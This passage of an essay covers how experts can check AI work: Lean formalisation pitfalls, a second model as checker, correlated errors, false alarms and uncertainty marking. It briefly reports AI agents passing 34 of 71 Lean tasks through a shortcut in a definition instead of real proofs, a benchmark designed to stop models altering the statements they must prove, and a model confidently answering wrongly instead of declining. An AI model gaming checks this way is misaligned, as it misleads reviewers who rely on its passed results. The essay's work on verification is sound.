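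Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what the mathematician intended. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026), which Tao co-wrote, uses Fermat's last theorem as an example. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If the formal version also allows zero, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a solution, and an AI system could produce a certified proof that the theorem is false.

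A translation can also make a false claim true. In an example from *FaithformBench* (2026), x had to satisfy 3ˣ = 5, and a translation model changed the type of x so that it had to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies that equation, so Lean will accept any conclusion about x.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often translating statements into Lean changes their meaning. They had an agent built on GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university textbooks. Lean accepted 87% of the translations as well-formed, but two AI judges agreed that only 58% kept the original meaning. Human reviewers confirmed that 54 of the 67 translations that passed Lean but not the judges were wrong. When the agent could see Lean's error messages, many more of its translations became well-formed, but nearly half of that gain came from translations that failed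 the check on meaning.

Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, the stricter of the two AI judges, accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and the same share of those by Claude Opus 5.5. The two judges rejected 54 of these models' translations for errors in meaning, but a further review found real errors in only 4 of them. However, Opus 5.5 did part of that review, so it was judging some of its own work.

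Even when the statement is right, the formal proof may not match the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, a faulty proof of the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors, so Lean confirmed the claim even though the written proof was wrong.

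Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's recent proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI published with a Lean version. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest result in the Lean code requires five, so the Lean result is weaker. They do not claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. A mathematician who needs only the theorem can therefore rely on the code, but one who uses the paper's estimate would be relying on a result that Lean has not checked.

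*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, shows how to prevent a model from altering the statement it has to prove. The benchmark has 68 open problems, each with a fixed Lean statement. A separate program accepts a proof only if it proves that exact statement, with the same definitions and no extra assumptions. Where software had translated a problem into Lean, Bloom, a mathematician, checked the translation for accuracy. Definitions need the same protection. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that in one project, 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed by using a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof.

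The statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, so an expert can read them closely. But most professional work has no formal statement to prove. Lean can't establish that a diagnosis is right or that a contract will protect a client.

### A second AI model as checker

A reviewer who can't read everything can ask a second AI model to read it all, but its help is limited if it makes the same errors as the first. Suppose two models each process the same 1,000 items and get 100 wrong, and the reviewer checks only the items on which they disagree. The table is for the case where the models give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong on an item.

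| | Errors are independent | Half of the errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| Items both models get wrong | 10 | 50 |
| Items the reviewer checks | 180 | 100 |
| First model's errors that she finds | 90 | 50 |
| Chance that an item they agree on is wrong | 1.2% | 5.6% |

When the models share errors, they disagree less often, so the reviewer has less to check and may feel more confident. But five times as many errors go undetected.

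Zhang and colleagues, who studied the Lean translations, cite two 2025 papers as evidence that different models' errors are correlated. They don't treat agreement between their two judges as independent confirmation. An expert checked 70 translations that both judges had accepted and found 3 wrong.

Different models find partly different errors. In Litvak's test, the best system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, while all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so adding a different model helped more than rerunning the same one. Zubeldia and colleagues found that Skepthical and Claude Code, the best systems for citation and numerical errors in astrophysics, caught the same errors about as often as expected by chance. Skepthical caught 80% of the numerical errors and Claude Code caught 91%, so together they would catch about 98%.

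Both studies used errors planted in existing papers, so they don't show how well one model catches the errors that another makes on its own. The best evidence on that still comes from CriticGPT, which caught errors in ChatGPT's answers that people had missed, even though OpenAI built both systems.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. The eleven systems in his test made 3,641 comments on ten papers, about 364 per paper. Many must be repeats, and some may identify real problems in the original papers, but a person would have to sort through them. For most systems in Zubeldia and colleagues' study, fewer than 10% of the comments on unaltered papers were false alarms, but 30% of the comments about mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. AI judges and automated calculations produced these figures, and no person checked them.

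Asking a model to look harder for errors can also produce more false alarms. A short prompt listing the kinds of error to look for raised GPT-5.5's catch rate in astrophysics from 61% to 69%, but raised the share of false alarms from 9% to 17%.

All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were omissions. In one paper, he deleted the details of its preregistration (a public plan that researchers file before a study) and a statement that it reported every measure. Without these, a reader can't tell whether the researchers tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked. A reviewer could catch this omission with a checklist of what every such paper should contain.

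### Making AI errors easier to spot

Schneier and Sanders propose two ways to deal with AI's strange mistakes. Developers could build models whose mistakes are more like people's, or build new systems to correct models' mistakes. Skepthical and the program that protects Lean statements are examples of correction systems.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues made Gemini fail more like people do by having it imitate students who lacked particular skills. But it did so by getting more problems wrong, which would make it a worse tool for work. A developer could instead try to remove errors on items that people find easy. If GPT-5.6 Sol made no errors on the 57 Dutch puzzles that all three people solved, a reviewer could skip more than a quarter of the test without missing any of the model's errors.

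Admitting doubt is a more useful human habit for models to copy. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and marks 100 as uncertain, including 30 of the wrong ones. Wrong answers are then about 8 times as likely to be marked as right answers are (a likelihood ratio of about 8). A reviewer who checks only the marked answers finds 60% of the errors by checking a tenth of the answers. About 2% of the unmarked answers are still wrong, and she may trust them too much.

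Models that often decline to answer, such as GPT-5-mini, are a step in this direction, although when even Claude Fable 5.1 doesn't know an answer, it usually gives a wrong one instead of declining. Other models can also supply the marks, as they did with the case-by-case accuracy ratings that physicians saw in the second Pakistani trial.

### What the expert still has to do

In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) suggests that for formal proofs we let the computer check the answer and "let the human check the question." An expert's knowledge of the subject lets her notice that Fermat's theorem excludes zero, that the contract sets a 5% commission, or that a paper lacks a disclosure.

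She also has to judge which errors matter, since a list of 50 comments may contain one that overturns the conclusion. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors that ranged from typos to contradictions between a paper's abstract and its results. An extra derivative in an estimate may make no difference, or it may break a later step that depends on the stronger version. She can only tell if she understands how the proof uses the estimate.

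In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) argues that people should do more than check the statement. He thinks a proof is incomplete if no person can properly explain it, even if a computer has verified it, and that authors should publish only results they could present clearly in an expert-level talk. He mainly wants mathematicians to understand their results, but an author who has to explain each step may also find a mismatch between the written proof and the formal one.

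Kahneman and Klein count recognising an unfamiliar situation as part of real expertise. Since AI work rarely looks strange, a reviewer needs to watch for changes in the input or the tool itself, such as the first spreadsheet after months of text files, a contract under foreign law, or a new version of the model. After such a change, the tool's past results are weak evidence of how it will perform, and she should check everything or take a new random sample.
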